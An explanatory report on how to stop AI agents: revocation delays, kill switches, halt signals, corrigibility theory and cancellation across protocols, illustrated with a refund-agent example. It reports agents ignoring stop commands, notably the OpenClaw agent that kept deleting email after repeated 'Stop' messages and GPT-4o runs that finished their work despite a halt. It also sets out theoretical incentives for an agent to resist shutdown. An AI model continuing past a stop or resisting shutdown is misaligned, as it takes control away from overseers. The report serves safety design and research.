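Many services use two kinds of credential, both issued by an authorisation server. The agent presents an access token with each request and uses a longer-lasting refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires. Revoking the refresh token stops the agent from getting new access tokens, but the one it already holds may still work.

Whether a service can detect that a token has been revoked depends on the token's format. A reference token is a meaningless string that the service has to look up with the authorisation server, and the lookup shows whether the token has been revoked. A self-contained token carries its own permissions and expiry time, protected by a digital signature. The service can verify it without contacting the authorisation server, but that check doesn't detect a revocation.

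*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the security company ERNW, found that an access token could keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disabled the user's account and revoked its refresh tokens. ERNW studied human users' tokens, but the same delay occurs when an agent holds a self-contained token.

Suppose the kettle agent receives a one-hour token at 2:00 and the employee revokes its access at 2:10. The token still works until 3:00, so the agent can issue 600 more refunds at a rate of one every five seconds. Each is €40 too high, so the shop overpays by €24,000.

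The following table gives the longest gap under different arrangements, at the same rate of refunds.

| Arrangement | Longest gap | Refunds in the gap | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token with no live check | 60 minutes | 720 | €28,800 |
| Five-minute token with no live check | 5 minutes | 60 | €2,400 |
| Live notice, at Microsoft's stated maximum delay | 15 minutes | 180 | €7,200 |
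| Live notice, at the speeds ERNW usually saw for SharePoint and Teams | 10 to 40 seconds | 2 to 8 | €80 to €320 |

If revocations come at random moments in a token's life, the average gap without a live check is half the longest one.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests token lifetimes of about five minutes. Microsoft, whose access tokens last an hour by default, tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its products less reliable and more annoying to use without removing the risk. Annoyance is less of a problem for an agent that works unattended, but reliability still matters. With five-minute tokens, an outage at the authorisation server would stop every agent within five minutes.

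Checking access live at every request nearly closes the gap but adds a network trip each time. According to ERNW, Microsoft considers this too expensive at its scale and instead has Entra notify services when someone revokes access. ERNW tested 740 of Microsoft's own services and found that only 33 supported these notices. Even with those services, the program requesting a token has to ask for one that responds to the notices.

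Live revocation covers less for software than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies to software only for requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the interface to many of the company's products. It also excludes managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft's cloud handles for the program.

Live notices can even lengthen the delay before access ends. Microsoft relies on them to end access early, so it lets some of the tokens they cover last up to 28 hours. If an event that should end access does not trigger a notice, such a token can keep working for over a day longer than an ordinary one.

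The kettle shop's payment processor is a separate company, and ERNW found no public way for outside services to receive Microsoft's notices. The shop therefore depends on the processor's own system to block refunds. If the processor looks up the shop's key at every request, revoking the key blocks the next refund.

Okta, another identity company, describes a kill switch with the same gap. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and the authorisation server by hand. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. Disabling the authorisation server also affects any other agents that get their tokens from it.

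### When a revocation arrives but does not work

A confirmation that a revocation has arrived does not prove that it has taken effect. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 16 cloud servers with eight gateways. Two receivers each passed revocations to four of the gateways. The researchers then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways.

That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its four gateways kept accepting the old credential, and 112 of 225 later calls took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a second set of 30 on new servers. The researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the gateways they cut off, so the result does not estimate how often revocations fail in practice.

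They also tested revocation with a live agent working on ten file and database tasks. Once every gateway had applied the revocation, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the link was blocked, the gateways let through 344 calls, which made 145 changes.

Until the receivers store the revocation, a successful stop and a failed one can produce identical records, so an operator who sees only those records cannot tell them apart. Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is blocking the credential and no forbidden change has appeared during a set observation period. The result covers only the gateways on the operator's list.

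### What happens to sub-agents

Authority usually passes from a person to an agent and from that agent to its sub-agents. Krti Tallam, in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, requires every step to pass on no more than it holds. If K₀ is the person's set of permissions and Kₙ is that of the last agent in the chain, the last agent may use only the permissions that appear in every set:

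K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Suppose the employee may issue refunds, send email and change prices. The main agent receives permission to issue refunds and send email, and it gives the sub-agent that writes to customers permission only to send email. That sub-agent cannot issue a refund, even if an attacker takes it over.

This limits the damage a sub-agent can do, but it doesn't stop the sub-agent when its parent stops. Under Tallam's formula, a sub-agent's permissions are based on what each party held at the moment of delegation, and they end only when their time limits expire. If the employee withdraws the main agent's email permission at 2:10, a sub-agent that received it at 2:00 keeps it until the sub-agent's own time limit expires, unless the system also restricts the sub-agent directly.

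A sub-agent may also run as a separate process with its own token. If the main agent issued that token without contacting a central server, the server may have no record of it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes revoking chains of tokens issued this way as a "largely unsolved" problem.

One remedy ties the sub-agent's credential to its parent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) summarises a scheme in which the parent must regularly prove that it is still running, and its sub-agents lose their authority when the proofs stop. If the shop required a proof every 30 seconds, the email sub-agent could keep its authority for roughly 30 seconds after the main agent stopped. However, a crash of the main agent would also stop the sub-agent searching for further buyers.

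Another remedy is for the service to check every link in the delegation chain before it accepts a request. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that this lets an operator revoke any branch, but each additional level of delegation adds delay.

When a sub-agent has more than one parent, revoking a whole branch can stop work that should continue. Suppose the email sub-agent also works for the shop's warranty department. If the employee revokes everything below the refund agent, warranty customers stop receiving email. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking the link between two agents instead, so that a sub-agent with another valid parent can keep working.

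Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that if the shared sub-agent keeps running, it might send the refund agent's remaining emails on the warranty department's authority. Their protocol records which parent's authority supports each piece of work. When a parent is revoked, work that depended on it must end or be formally transferred to another parent whose authority is sufficient by itself.

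Zhu and Wang also simulated an action that was already scheduled when the stop arrived. Neither cancelling the task nor withdrawing the parent's authority prevented it. Blocking it also required a barrier at the service that would carry it out. When evidence is missing, their system reports the outcome as indeterminate and does not treat a timeout as a successful stop.

### Restricting an agent instead of stopping it

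Restricting an agent can leave the useful part of its work running. If the shop gives the refund agent read-only access, the agent can still look up orders and list the buyers who are owed money. If the shop withdraws only the refund tool, the agent can still do this work, but it can also send email, which the shop may not want.

*Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the maximum permissions an agent's credential allows from the permissions the agent currently has. An operator can then reduce the current permissions without revoking the credential, and restore them later without issuing a new one.

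A rate limit gives people more time to respond. At one refund a minute, the kettle agent could issue 60 wrong refunds in an hour instead of 720, and the overpayment would be €2,400. A limit on the total number of operations caps the loss however long the response takes, which is why *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends it for cases where revocation may be late. With a credential good for 20 refunds, the shop could overpay by at most €800, but it would have to renew the credential after every 20 refunds, even if they were all correct.

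Tallam replaces the usual choice between allowing and denying an action with six interventions.

| Intervention | What happens | Tallam's example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent waits until a condition is true or an optional time limit runs out | The system holds a high-impact tool call while it rechecks the agent's permissions |
| Escalate | A person or a more authorised agent decides | A plan exceeds a risk threshold, so a person must accept or reject it |
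| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | A tool has broader access than the current step needs, so the system reduces it for that call |
| Modify | The system rewrites an action before it happens | The system replaces a sensitive identifier with a stand-in |
| Defer | The action waits for a condition, and the system reconsiders at a deadline | The system waits for a security check of the computer involved |
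| Roll back | The agent returns to a checkpoint and the system compensates for later side effects | A tool's response reveals an unintended effect |

For the kettle agent, modifying the action may be best. A rule with access to the purchase price could change the request from €80 to €40 before it reached the processor, and the agent would continue as if it had requested €40. Deferring a refund would be safer than pausing with a time limit, because the system makes a new decision about a deferred refund at the deadline.

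Restrictions fail if an agent can achieve the same result another way. In Tallam's customer-support example, an agent avoids the approval threshold for refunds by issuing several small credits. The proposed answer is to require approval for anything that gives a customer money, whichever tool the agent uses. This closes the loophole, but the kettle shop would then have to approve every €40 refund.

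Tallam tested only the software that makes these decisions, with a simulated agent and simulated enforcement. The software calculated the permitted actions correctly for all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the parent lacked. Decisions took roughly 5 to 15 microseconds on average. In a replayed attack that read confidential data and then tried to send a message outside the company, its decision was to narrow the agent's permissions.

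These tests support the rules for delegation, but they do not show that the interventions would control a live agent. Tallam argues, without a formal proof, that the six interventions cover every decision such a system needs. A rate limit does not obviously fit any of them, although repeated deferrals could produce one. The design also needs software that allows intervention at seven points in an agent's work. Almost all agent software allows it just before a tool call takes effect, but few products allow it earlier, when the agent forms its plan.

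### What commercial kill switches do

MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, lets an administrator quarantine a single agent. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, model proxies (programs that relay requests from agents to a model) then refuse any request whose token carries that agent's identifier. The customer must give each agent a unique identifier and add the kill-switch policy to every proxy it wants to protect. The feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves.

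MuleSoft makes broader claims in its launch announcement, which lists stops for a single request, a session, one agent or a whole customer account. According to the documentation, quarantine blocks only the model proxies that have the policy, although MuleSoft promises in the announcement that it blocks every proxy at once. MuleSoft also promises that one click returns an agent to exactly the state it was in before the stop, but that can't include changes in outside systems.

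MuleSoft offers a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop. The hard stop suits the kettle agent better.

The security company CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch in November 2026. CrowdStrike says an administrator can terminate a running agent, prevent it from restarting on a chosen computer or group of computers, and cut its access to the company network. The announcement says termination works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the computer where the agent runs. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* also describes endpoint termination as planned. CrowdStrike (2026) summarises the product as quick control over access to AI models, so the first version seems closer to MuleSoft's switch than to one that kills a process.

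The block on restarting applies only to the computers the administrator selects, so the refund agent could run again if the shop's scheduler can start it on a server outside that group.

JetStream Security's switch acts on permissions. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* reports the company's claim that it can revoke one agent's access while the others keep running, and restore that access later. JetStream maps each agent's permissions to an accountable owner in advance. The claim is plausible for agents that have their own permissions, but if two agents shared a key to an outside service, any switch that revoked the key would cut off both.

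TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists Straiker as a competitor whose product can suspend an agent or revoke its access to particular tools and data.

No independent test of the MuleSoft, CrowdStrike or JetStream switch appears to be public. The closest evidence comes from ERNW and from Liu and colleagues, who tested other systems and found that revocations can arrive late or fail to reach every gateway. A buyer could run a similar test by stopping one agent during a harmless task, then checking that its next call fails at every service and that the other agents still work.

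### Finding the right agent

In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop before the damage is done, or proving afterwards what it did.

In the kettle case, the employee sees refunds of €80, but the main agent may be passing on a doubled amount that it received from the sub-agent searching old orders. In that case, stopping the main agent would end the refunds without removing the error. Even with a switch that stops only the chosen agent, the employee would still have to find out which agent introduced the mistake.

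MuleSoft argues that a reversible stop makes it reasonable to act on a suspicion, because a mistaken stop loses only seconds of work. This holds for the shop's order search, where a mistaken pause does little harm, but an agent stopped halfway through a payment may need careful checking before it can continue.

The employee may not yet know which agent to stop, so the shop could begin with a wider restriction. It could withdraw the refund tool from every agent and hold outgoing emails about refunds, while leaving order searches running. Once staff have traced the doubled amount to its source, they can restore the other agents one at a time.

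## Does an agent stop when it is told to?

The employee at the kettle shop may have no dashboard, no credential to revoke and no access to the server, and so can only type "Stop" in the chat window. Unless the harness has code that recognises this as a command, it adds the message to the history and sends it to the model with everything else. The refunds then end only if the model's next reply doesn't request another.

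### An inbox in February 2026

Summer Yue, who directs work on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, has described how such a stop can fail. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through messaging apps, and told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot. Yue's instruction to wait had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a harness shortens a history that is too long for the model. Compaction dropped the instruction, and the agent began running commands to trash old emails. From her phone, Yue asked at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW"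 at 6:03. The commands continued until she ran to the computer hosting the agent and stopped it there.

Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds. These accounts seem to come from Yue's post, which gives no number. Her screenshot is decent evidence that the agent continued after she told it to stop, but not of how many emails she lost.

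Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*. Compaction explains why the agent started without permission, but not why three new messages didn't stop it. The harness may have held the messages back until the run ended, or the model may have received them and continued anyway, and the screenshot is consistent with both.

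OpenClaw's next changes moved more of the decision to stop from the model to the harness. The release notes for beta version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) list new phrases that trigger a stop, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". Both match Yue's messages, although the notes do not mention her. The phrase must be the whole message, so "stop attaching receipts" does not end a run. For the same reason, an employee who types "Stop, you're paying them double" would probably not trigger the stop, leaving the decision to the model.

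### A standard request to stop

Yue could at least write to her agent, but the owner of a server usually cannot write to an agent that someone else has sent to it. Thamilvendhan Munirathinam's *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, published in June 2026, proposes a message for this purpose, the Recuse Signal, which the server adds to output the agent already reads. It is modeled on robots.txt, the file that website owners use to ask automated visitors to leave certain pages alone, and both depend on those visitors complying voluntarily.

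The signal begins with a line in a fixed format, which gives the version of the standard, a directive, and details such as a reason and an ID for the records. A plain-language explanation follows. Three directives apply when an agent connects: "deny" means the agent should leave, "throttle" means it should go slowly, and "warn" means it may continue after acknowledging a notice. The fourth, "halt", is for an agent that is already working.

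After a halt, an agent that follows the standard must not issue further commands or treat unfinished work as a reason to continue. It may complete the smallest step that leaves things in a safe state, and should then report what it has done and why it stopped. For the kettle agent, sending an email to explain a refund it has just paid might count, but refunding the next buyer would not.

### What running agents did with a halt

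Munirathinam had agents check a server's health over SSH, a common way to log in to a remote machine. Each agent chose its own commands to find the disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then had to write a summary. The instruction to halt came after the first or second command. In some runs it appeared at the end of the command's output, where a real server would put it, and in others as a message in the conversation.

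| Model | Where the halt appeared | Runs that acknowledged it | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Tool output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated | Tool output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tool output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In the first 40 runs, the two OpenAI models issued about 2.5 more commands on average after the halt request, which was roughly the rest of the job. When the request appeared in the conversation, the models noticed it but otherwise behaved the same. They tended to finish the checks, write the summary and only then mention the request, sometimes with an apology.

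These agents may have been winding down. Two more read-only commands do no harm, and the scoring does not distinguish an agent that wraps up quickly from one that disregards the halt. But the standard forbids both, and for the kettle agent, 2.5 more tool calls could mean two or three more wrong refunds.

There is also a good reason for a model to ignore a halt instruction in tool output. Attackers hide instructions in web pages and emails, so developers train models to give text from tools less weight than instructions from the operator or user. A model that ignores a halt instruction at the end of a disk report may be doing what its developers trained it to do. This doesn't explain the runs where the halt instruction was in the conversation.

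Gemini's result shows that at least one model will obey such a message. The samples are small, so Gemini's true rate of obeying on this task could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, and GPT-4o mini's could be as high as 17%. Those ranges do not overlap, so the difference between the two models is probably real. But all three models date from 2024 or 2025, the task had about four steps, and no comparable test of the leading models of late 2026 appears to be public.

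Related research gives some reason for caution about newer models. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by having users add to, revise or withdraw their requests while the agents were browsing the web. Strong models still had difficulty with these changes. Some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests.

### Asking an agent to leave before it starts

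A request may work better before the agent has begun its task. Munirathinam gave agents a simpler job, checking how full a disk was, and put a request for automated visitors to leave in the login notice. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 of their runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Llama 3.3 70B registered the notice in only three runs and withdrew in none of them.

Munirathinam concludes that cooperative requests are less effective once a task is under way. The OpenAI models' results fit this conclusion, but Gemini's don't, since it stopped in 16 of 20 runs midway through a task and withdrew in only 11 of 20 at the start. Twenty runs of each kind are too few to establish that Gemini is more likely to comply midway. But GPT-4o mini always withdrew at login and never stopped midway, so a shop that has tested only one kind of request knows little about how agents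 will respond to the other.

The agent's own instructions can also override the server's notice. When the instructions said that the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, while GPT-4o mini still withdrew in all five. GPT-4o may have been right, because an owner can permit what a general notice forbids. But someone could exploit this behaviour by falsely claiming to have the owner's permission.

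Requests for a restriction had no measurable effect. Under "throttle", agents issued about as many commands as they did with no notice, although Gemini usually needed only one command for the job and so had little to slow down. Under "warn", no agent acknowledged the notice in 100 runs.

### Taking the decision away from the model

In a final experiment, Munirathinam had code in the harness read every tool result and end the loop as soon as the halt line appeared, so the model never got another turn. In tests with six models on a simulated task, the harness stopped all 120 runs that contained a halt and none of the 60 that didn't.

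When the same models received the halt but the harness did not enforce it, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%). Gemini accounted for 20 of those, so the other five models stopped in only 8 of their 100 runs. Claude Sonnet 5, one of those five and newer than the other models in the study, stopped in at most 5 of its 20 runs. Across all 120 runs, the models made 195 tool calls after the halt.

The perfect score shows that the code works but is little evidence of how agents behave. The harness always ends the loop once it finds the line, and Munirathinam describes the result as true by construction. Like the framework cancellations that Khan tested, this mechanism can stop only what the harness controls. It would not affect an agent that acts outside that loop or one whose operator never installed the code.

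Strangers could also use such a harness to stop the agent. A customer who knew the format could paste a halt line into a support ticket, which would end the kettle agent's run when the agent opened the ticket. The shop would need to accept halts only from sources it trusts and have some way to verify them.

### When would an agent have a reason to accept a stop?

Theorists studied this question before agents like these existed. They used an idealised agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected value, according to whatever measure its designers gave it.

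*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the usual incentives to resist. Such an agent tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or shut it down, and does not manipulate or deceive its operators. It also tries to keep safety measures working, or at least reports when they break, and makes sure that any agents it creates are corrigible too.

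A simple shutdown button already causes trouble for the idealised agent. Say that finishing the refund list is worth 100 to it and a shutdown is worth 20. It then gains 80 by keeping people away from the button. If its designers make a shutdown worth more than 100, it gains by getting someone to press the button. One proposed remedy adds a bonus on shutdown that makes the two outcomes equal, in this case 80. If p is the probability that someone presses the button, the agent expects

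(1 − p) × 100 + p × (20 + 80) = 100

whatever p is. It has no reason to protect or to press the button, but it also has no reason to repair a broken one or to build one into its sub-agents. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that learn from rewards. In its example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Whenever it rains, a person switches off the robot and brings it in. These interruptions reduce the reward the robot gets from working outside, so it may learn to stay indoors, even though carrying boxes is the more important job. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it learns, so that its behaviour approaches what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

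Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning method. Q-learning, a standard method, has it as long as the agent can still explore enough, because it scores each step by the best action available next, even if an interruption forces a different one. Sarsa, a related method, scores each step by the action that actually follows, so it needs a small change to have the property.

These results concern learning, so they do not predict whether a finished model will obey "Stop" during a run. They are more relevant to training, which may favour behaviour that avoids interruptions if the developer scores every interrupted run as a failure.

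*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues (2017), describes conditions under which an agent benefits from leaving its off switch alone. The agent is considering an action but doesn't know how valuable it would be to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the agent off.

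Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. A person who knows the true value will allow the action when it is good and veto it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The agent gains 3 by deferring because it is unsure of the action's value and the person knows it.

The advantage shrinks or disappears when the assumptions fail.

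| What changes | Value of acting at once | Value of letting the person decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 7 |
| The agent is certain that the action is good | 10 | 10 |
| The person makes the wrong choice 40% of the time | 4 | 3 |
| Waiting for the person costs 4 | 4 | 3 |
| The agent values the completed action at 10, even when it harms the person | 10 | 7 |

With an error rate of e, deferring is worth 7 − 10e, so the agent does better acting alone if the person is wrong more than 30% of the time. A delay has the same effect if it reduces the value of deferring by more than 3. In the second row, the agent gains nothing from the veto, so any loss from waiting would make acting the better choice. The agent's certainty can also be mistaken. If the kettle agent's instructions lead it to treat €80 as certainly correct, it sees nothing for the employee to correct.

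In the last row, the agent may value things other than what is good for the person. An agent trained mainly to finish tasks might resemble this one. That would fit the health-check runs, but nobody has shown that GPT-4o continued for this reason. Language models are not known to choose their replies by comparing expected values, so the game is more useful as a guide for designers than as a forecast of what a given model will do.

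### What developers ask of their models

Developers can also make accepting a stop one of the rules they train a model to follow. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The code would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the models must respect attempts to interrupt them and must not continue autonomous work after their authorisation expires. They also may not widen their own access or hide traces of their actions from human auditors. Businesses and people using the models can customise much of the models' behaviour but cannot switch these rules off. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026)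 reports that a model must abandon a task it cannot finish within the rules.

Other developers have similar rules. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct or shut them down, though they may object openly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids a model from adopting shutdown evasion as a goal in itself.

None of this is evidence that the models comply. Microsoft had not trained any current model on its draft, and it expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. The rules also leave open who may order a halt. The draft ranks the code itself first, then the operator's policies, then the user's instructions. A halt message from a third party's server doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels, so even a model that follows the code might have grounds to ignore it.

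Microsoft also plans to test its models against the code. InfoCom describes one scenario that checks whether a system stops a file transfer without undoing the completed steps on its own initiative. By that standard, a stopped kettle agent should not start charging customers to recover the extra €40, because each charge would be a new side effect nobody requested. The published examples are conversations that Microsoft generated with one of its own models, so they can test how a model answers a request to stop. A separate test is needed to check whether its tool calls then end, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini acknowledged every halt in the conversation and finished the job anyway.

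## Can one stop work across different frameworks?

A typed "Stop" can halt only the agent that reads it. The kettle job may involve several agents that run on different software and belong to different companies, and the employee wants one command that halts them all.

Suppose the shop sold some of the kettles through an online marketplace, and a returns company is handling those buyers. The shop's main agent, which runs on LangGraph, sends the list to the returns company's agent. That agent calls a refund tool on a third company's server, and the tool passes each refund to the payment processor.

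Two open protocols can connect these systems. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the first full version of A2A came out on March 12, 2026, and that more than 150 organisations support the protocol.

The shop could try to stop the job with a shared command that every system in the chain understands and passes on. It could also use a shared gate, a single program that must approve every refund, whichever agent requests it.

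### What the frameworks do not have in common

A stop command has to identify the work it stops. LangGraph identifies the shop's run by a thread ID, A2A assigns an ID to the delegated task, and MCP assigns one to each request to the refund tool. The processor then issues a reference for each refund. Since none of these systems has the others' IDs, the software at each boundary has to record which IDs belong together. Otherwise the employee can stop the shop's run but cannot identify the work it started elsewhere.

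"Cancelled" also means different things in different frameworks. A cancelled A2A task has ended permanently and accepts no more messages, whereas a cancelled run in the OpenAI Agents SDK can continue later from its saved state. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, gained a stable cancellation message in June 2026. The receiver may respond to it with an error or a valid partial result (*request cancellation stabilized*, 2026). Software that assumes a cancelled request did nothing would misread a partial result, such as a list of 40 buyers who already have their money.

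Even the same feature name can refer to different things. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) reviews eight families of agent software, including LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and notes that a component called "memory" may be a checkpoint, an event log, a searchable store or a library of skills. Checkpoints vary just as much, and only the framework that wrote a checkpoint can interpret its format.

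A "pause" command shared across frameworks would also take effect at different times. For example, LangGraph would pause after the current round, but CrewAI would pause only after the refund tool had run.

### Following one stop command

At 2:10 the employee presses Stop on the shop's dashboard, which asks LangGraph to drain the run. LangGraph finishes its current round before stopping. According to Ghumare, a program that sends an A2A message waits by default until the task ends or needs input. If a node in the shop's graph is waiting like this, the round lasts as long as the returns company's work, and the drain takes effect only after the refunds it should have prevented. A developer can avoid this by setting A2A to return immediately. The reply then includes the task ID, which the shop needs to cancel the task.

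Cancelling the node would end the wait but not the remote task. Because A2A lets a client reconnect to a running task, disconnecting does not count as a request to stop it. LangGraph's own stop functions act only on the shop's program, so the employee's command reaches the remote agent only if a developer has written code to forward it.

With that code in place, the shop sends a Cancel Task request with the task's ID and, optionally, extra information such as a reason. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows the returns company's server to return the task with its updated status, or to report that the task cannot be found or cannot be cancelled. The server should attempt the cancellation, but the specification does not guarantee success, because the task may already have finished or the server may not support cancellation at that stage. The refunds can therefore continue even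 if the server follows the specification.

Even the status "cancelled" doesn't prove that the work has stopped. a2akit, a toolkit for building A2A servers, gives the agent 60 seconds by default to stop, then records the task as cancelled whether or not it has. At one refund every five seconds, the agent could pay 12 more customers in that minute and keep paying after the shop saw the task marked as cancelled. A sample agent in a copy of A2A's JavaScript kit has a cancel function that does nothing. This is harmless in the sample, which only replies "Hello, world!", but a developer who builds on it has to remember to add the cancellation code.

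Google Cloud tells users of its hosted A2A service to expect no more updates about a task after they cancel it, if the agent supports cancelling. The shop would need other evidence that the refunds had ended, because an agent that kept working without sending updates would look the same as one that had stopped.

The command is perhaps easiest to lose inside the returns company. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the shop does not see its tools, memory or plans. Ghumare points out that the protocol does not describe the calls an agent makes inside its own process. The returns company's developers therefore decide whether cancelling an A2A task also cancels the run in their own framework, and whether that run cancels its open requests to the refund tool.

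How the returns agent cancels a request to the refund tool, the last link in the chain, depends on the connection. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), an agent connected over the web cancels a request by closing the stream that would carry the reply. The server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation, so a network fault can also cancel a refund that no one meant to stop. An agent that exchanges text directly with a tool program on its own machine instead cancels by sending a message with the request's ID.

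Either way, the server "should" stop the work, free its resources and send no reply. In technical standards, "should" allows exceptions, unlike "must". The server may ignore the message if it does not recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it. A refund in progress could easily be impossible to cancel.

The agent should ignore any reply that arrives after it has cancelled. Ignoring late replies is sensible in most software, but here it can hide a payment. If the refund tool reports success three seconds after 2:10, the returns agent discards the confirmation that a customer has just received €80.

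The Model Context Protocol (MCP) moved its separate rules for longer jobs into an optional extension in July 2026. The tool server answers a call with a task ID, and the agent checks back later for the result. MCP's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a cancel request with an empty reply, but lets the server decide whether and when to stop. After the request, the task may stay "working" or end as "completed". The agent may delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it sends the request.

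That deletion matters more since the July revision, which also removed the method for listing tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A returns company that has deleted a task ID now has no standard way to find out from the tool server what is still running. A2A has a List Tasks operation, so the shop can at least look up its own unfinished tasks at the returns company.

| Boundary | Stop request | Must the receiver stop? | How the command can get lost |
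|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to the shop's run | LangGraph drain | Yes, after the current round | The round is waiting for the returns company |
| Shop to returns company | A2A Cancel Task, with a task ID | No, only attempt it | Nobody wrote the forwarding code, or the server reports a stop that has not happened |
| Returns company's server to its own agent | Whatever its framework offers | A2A has no rule | The company never connected the two |
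| Returns agent to refund tool | Closed stream, MCP message or task cancel request | No | The tool cannot cancel a refund in progress |
| Refund tool to processor | The processor's own method, if it has one | Not after the commit point | The processor has already accepted the refund |

A stop command becomes less reliable with each boundary it has to cross. If each of the five boundaries independently passed it on 90% of the time, it would get through all five in only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases. The 90% figure is invented, but generous.

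### Standards work in 2026

A stricter standard could require each receiver to stop and to prove that it has stopped. Several people have proposed parts of such a standard to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Their proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit. A draft is valid for at most six months, and drafts such as *AIPF* (2026) carry a notice that they should be cited only as work in progress.

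*Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026) would address the false "cancelled" status. It separates four facts that a single status can blur: that the sender issued an instruction, that the receiver observed it, what the enforcement did, and whether anyone observed the effect. For the kettle job, the observation of the effect might be the processor's record that refunds had ended at 2:11. The draft also keeps gaps and conflicts in the records visible, but it defines neither a message for stopping an agent nor a format for the receipts.

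*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) proposes something closer to a shared gate, a service that would decide whether a particular action, with particular values, may happen now. The decision would be based on the money already spent, the state of any approvals and a kill switch. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) deals with agents' identities, and includes revocation lists and a way to push revocations to other systems.

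These proposals overlap, and the field has not settled on a shared design. Vandoulas (2026), in *AIDP*, writes that current systems use ad hoc mechanisms with no formal meaning for revocation. Park and Siddique (2026), in *AI Agent Internet Architecture*, list revocation races and duplicate execution among the security problems and recommend that the IETF coordinate its agent work as a whole. The work is still at an early stage; another IETF draft surveys MCP and A2A to prepare for "possible standards activity".

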